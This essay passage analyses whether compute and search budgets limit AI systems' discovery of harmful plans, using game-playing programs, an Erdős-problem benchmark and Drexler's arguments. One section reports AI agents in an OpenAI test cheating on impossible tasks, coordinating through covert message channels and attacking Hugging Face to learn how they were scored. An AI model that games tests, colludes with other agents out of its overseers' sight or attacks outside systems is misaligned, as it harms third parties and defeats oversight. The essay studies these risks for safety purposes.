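Whether the exchange is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the system will be used. Tenfold training costs an extra $9C$ and saves 14/15 of the search cost $t$ on each decision, so it pays for itself after

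$$N = \frac{9C}{\tfrac{14}{15}\,t} \approx 9.6\,\frac{C}{t}$$

decisions. If the original training cost as much as a billion searches, which is about the number in AlphaGo Zero's first run, the developer breaks even after roughly 10 billion decisions. A popular service might reach that number and a specialist one probably wouldn't. But when an operator caps the search, the developer can't choose the cheaper option, and training becomes the main way to make the system stronger. A cap on search can thus push more of the optimization into training.

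Extra training may replace an unusually large amount of search in Hex. On a 9×9 board, Jones's best programs learned to play almost perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card, so a network could learn nearly everything that search would have found. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network remained far weaker on its own than when combined with search.

Ratings also describe average play, and two programs with the same rating can fail in different places. Work by Neumann and Gros suggests where. In the games of their AlphaZero programs, the frequency of a position followed Zipf's law, which means that the position ranked $n$th by frequency came up in proportion to

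$$\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the thousandth most common position comes up a thousandth as often as the most common one. Training reduced the error on common positions first. In checkers and in Oware, a board game with seeds and pits, the larger networks eventually became worse players. They had improved on late-game positions, which are very common in these games but matter little, and had got worse on early positions that matter more.

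Extra training is therefore a better substitute for search in common situations than in rare ones. This supports Drexler's side of the argument. Training has probably not taught a system a harmful plan that works only in some unusual situation, so the system would need search to find it.

### A rare plan and a million tasks

Jones noticed that a Hex program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. He suggested that playing Hex might amount to drawing strategies from a pool in proportion to compute, but said the match could be a coincidence.

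If attempts at a task work like such draws, it is easy to calculate what a budget does. The following numbers are invented, and they assume that every attempt is independent. A system makes $k$ attempts on each of $N$ tasks, and each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing a particular harmful plan. The expected number of times the plan comes up is

$$N \times k \times p$$

The budget sets $k$, training sets $p$, and the number of customers sets $N$.

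| Chance per attempt | Attempts per task | Tasks | Chance that the plan comes up at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 6,900 | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1,000,000 | Almost 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

A limit of 100 attempts per task makes the rare plan very unlikely to appear in any single task, but over a million tasks it should appear about 100 times. If training raises the plan's chance to 1% per attempt, it is more likely than not to appear within a single task's 100 attempts. Even with only one attempt per task, it would appear in about one task out of 100.

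Cutting the budget to a tenth cuts the expected number of discoveries to a tenth, whatever the other numbers in the table are. That could be very worthwhile for someone who runs a system on a few hundred sensitive tasks. But a company with a million customers would still expect about 10 discoveries instead of 100, so it would need some other protection as well.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the plan comes up in every attempt on one task in a million, and never on any other task. The average chance per attempt is still one in a million. But the system finds the plan on one task in a million whether it makes 100 attempts on each task or one, so a smaller budget doesn't make the plan rarer. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, since a model given the same task twice tends to produce similar plans.

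A plan also has to be chosen before it can do damage. If a system makes 100 attempts and picks one at random, the chance that it acts on the rare plan is one in a million, the same as with a single attempt. Extra attempts add to the risk when the selection favors the harmful plan, for example because it passes a test more easily than the harmless ones do. An operator who can't reduce the number of attempts might therefore reduce the risk by improving the test.

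### What $300 buys on an open problem

Unsolved mathematical problems can show what a fixed budget does when training can't have supplied the answer. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems during the twentieth century, and many remain open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures connected with Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

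Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to prove the conjecture or its negation in the proof-checking language Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, including its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. They warn that these extra results aren't a benchmark score, because the attempts didn't follow a fixed plan. But they published the cost of all 14 successes, so readers can count how many would have fitted under different cost limits.

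| Limit per attempt | Successes that cost less | Different conjectures settled |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 1 |
| $200 | 6 | 2 |
| $300 | 10 | 2 |
| $500 | 12 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 13 | 5 |
| No limit | 14 | 5 |

The limit clearly mattered. With a $300 limit, Astra would have lost all its recorded successes on the other three conjectures, and with a $100 limit it would have lost most of its successes on the first two. These counts are only a rough guide, since a model that knows it has less money might work differently. A similar problem affected the main test, because Astra's prices weren't public yet and the software charged it at Sol's, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs afterwards and threw out one success that had really cost $405, but during the test Astra had seen a balance that was too high.

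More money didn't help with every conjecture. Astra never settled 63 of them, although 56 of those received between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in all. For most of these problems, a moderately larger budget evidently doesn't remove the obstacle.

Astra disproved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and proved the other in all four, so those successes weren't luck. Sol failed on both, although $300 bought roughly twice as many of its tokens. Testers who had judged a $300 limit safe from Sol's results would have been wrong about Astra.

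Astra's repeated successes also differed from one another. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs also contain three. That would be odd if Astra had been recalling one stored solution. They also caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts need time to judge how much is new. Astra's solutions may therefore be new combinations rather than unprecedented strategies.

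A harmful plan should be easier to find than a proof in one respect, because it doesn't have to be written in a formal language such as Lean. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than having the idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A budget that is too small for a Lean proof may therefore be large enough for the idea behind it. In another respect a harmful plan should be harder to find, because a model can use Lean to check a proof immediately but has no equally reliable way to check whether a plan would work in the world.

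### Findings that outlive the task

Setting a budget for each task assumes that the system starts each one afresh. If it can keep what it finds, it only needs to make a discovery that takes a lot of computation once.

The AlphaZero loop does this deliberately. With language models, it can happen less directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 Erdős conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI notes that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. One of Astra's disproofs cost $1,384, and a model trained on it could presumably reproduce it for a tiny fraction of that.

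This hasn't affected the benchmark yet, because all the models Epoch AI had evaluated by then were trained on data collected before anyone solved any of the problems. When it does, Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare models on the rest. An operator who relies on a budget for safety has no similar remedy, because the model will already contain the knowledge.

Findings can spread without any retraining. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within a few days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Drexler's design for an AI engineering service includes a shared library that stores new designs for later tasks to build on. Those tasks could reuse a bad idea from the library as easily as a good one.

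Still, each of these routes gives people a place to intervene. Developers decide what goes into the training data and the library. Drexler's design includes screening before anyone uses a product, and the work of screening, like the work of discovery, is spread across tasks because one check protects every later task. It is also easier to recognize a harmful plan once it is finished than to foresee it. Screening will miss plans whose harm isn't apparent even on inspection, and for those a strict rule that nothing carries over between tasks would be safer. Drexler thought it natural to run fixed systems with no memory of earlier problems. But under such a rule, the system also forgets everything useful.

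### Agents that pool their budgets

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs how about 1,200 of them came to work together.

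Some agents were given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Agents that joined later could read what earlier ones had learned. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

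With the invented numbers above, one agent with 100 attempts has a 0.01% chance of finding the rare plan. If 1,200 such agents share their results, the chance that at least one finds it is about 11%, and then all 1,200 have it even though none has exceeded its budget.

The investigators were unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact their report. The exact counts may therefore be off, but the main pattern is based on messages written by the agents under investigation. The incident can't show how much the sharing added, because nobody ran the same agents with the same budgets but no way to communicate.

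The OpenAI case also bears on Drexler's argument that collusion between AI systems would be fragile. He listed conditions that favour collusion: few participants, similar participants, no need for everyone to join in, and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Most of these fit the agents at OpenAI. They came from one company, were taking the same test and could read each other's messages, and the project survived although most agents never joined. The exception was the number of participants, which was large and seems to have helped by supplying more workers. The comparison is loose, because Drexler was discussing systems that conspire to deceive the people who consult them. But it suggests that being similar and able to read each other's messages matters more than having few participants.

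Defenders of budgets can fairly blame this incident on a failure of isolation, since each agent would have had only its own resources if the agents had been unable to communicate. The incident is a reason to limit the total compute that a group of connected agents can use, and to treat any unexpected channel between them as a breach of that limit.

### Cheaper inference and familiar harms

A fixed budget also becomes a weaker limit over time. A dollar limit allows more computation whenever prices fall, and a token limit allows more work whenever a system learns to use tokens more efficiently, as Astra did in the ARC games. In Hex, each tenfold increase in training let a given amount of search achieve what had previously taken about 15 times as much.

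An operator could lower the limit in step with these gains to keep effective search roughly constant. This is feasible, but it requires regular tests on each new model to find out how much effective search the old limit now allows. It also gives up much of the improvement that customers are paying for, and a company will find it hard to keep lowering its limit if its competitors don't lower theirs.

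Some harmful plans need no search because they are already well known. Drexler described crashing a power grid to profit from a falling share price in a couple of sentences, and a language model can learn the plan from those sentences in training. If the testers also know of such a plan, it isn't dangerous novelty, so it doesn't contradict the claim that small budgets limit novelty. But limiting novelty provides only partial safety, because known plans can still do harm and most fraud is unoriginal.

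A tight budget can also stop a system from carrying out a plan that it could easily name. Breaking into a well-defended system takes many steps that depend on details of the target, and no training text contains them all. The agents at OpenAI needed days of joint work, even though cheating on a test is a familiar idea. Testers can also look directly for familiar harms, which they can't do for unforeseen ones.

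### Accidents when a system can't search enough

The brittleness of learned policies supports, up to a point, the claim that small budgets limit dangerous novelty. A system that tries something truly new is, almost by definition, in a situation that its training hardly covered, and learned policies tend to make more mistakes there. These mistakes add up over a long plan. More search might let the system notice and repair them, but a small budget prevents that extra search.

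A failed plan can also do harm. A program that fails halfway through reorganizing a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. A system with very little search also makes such mistakes in its ordinary work whenever a case is unusual enough, so it can cause accidents without anyone intending harm.

KataGo needed a little search to avoid passing too early, so removing the search to make the program less inventive would have restored that weakness. Longer reasoning likewise often protected OpenAI's early reasoning models from attacks.

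A limit on a system's budget doesn't limit its attackers. KataGo's budget per move had no effect on how much its opponents could search for a way to beat it, and once they had found the ring attack, people could copy it. If a company restricts its own system but leaves outsiders free to study it, they may find the dangerous idea themselves.

It may be better to divide a system's compute between producing plans and checking them than to cut the total, because the two uses affect risk differently. Drexler recommended having several different systems propose answers and several others criticize them. Checking reduces risk if the critics look for harm, but a critic that scores only task success will help select harmful plans that work.

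Critics also use compute, so an operator will want to run them only on the cases that need them. The system's own confidence is a poor guide to which cases those are, as KataGo's losses showed. A more dependable rule would be to require a check whenever a mistaken action would be serious or impossible to undo, regardless of the system's confidence.
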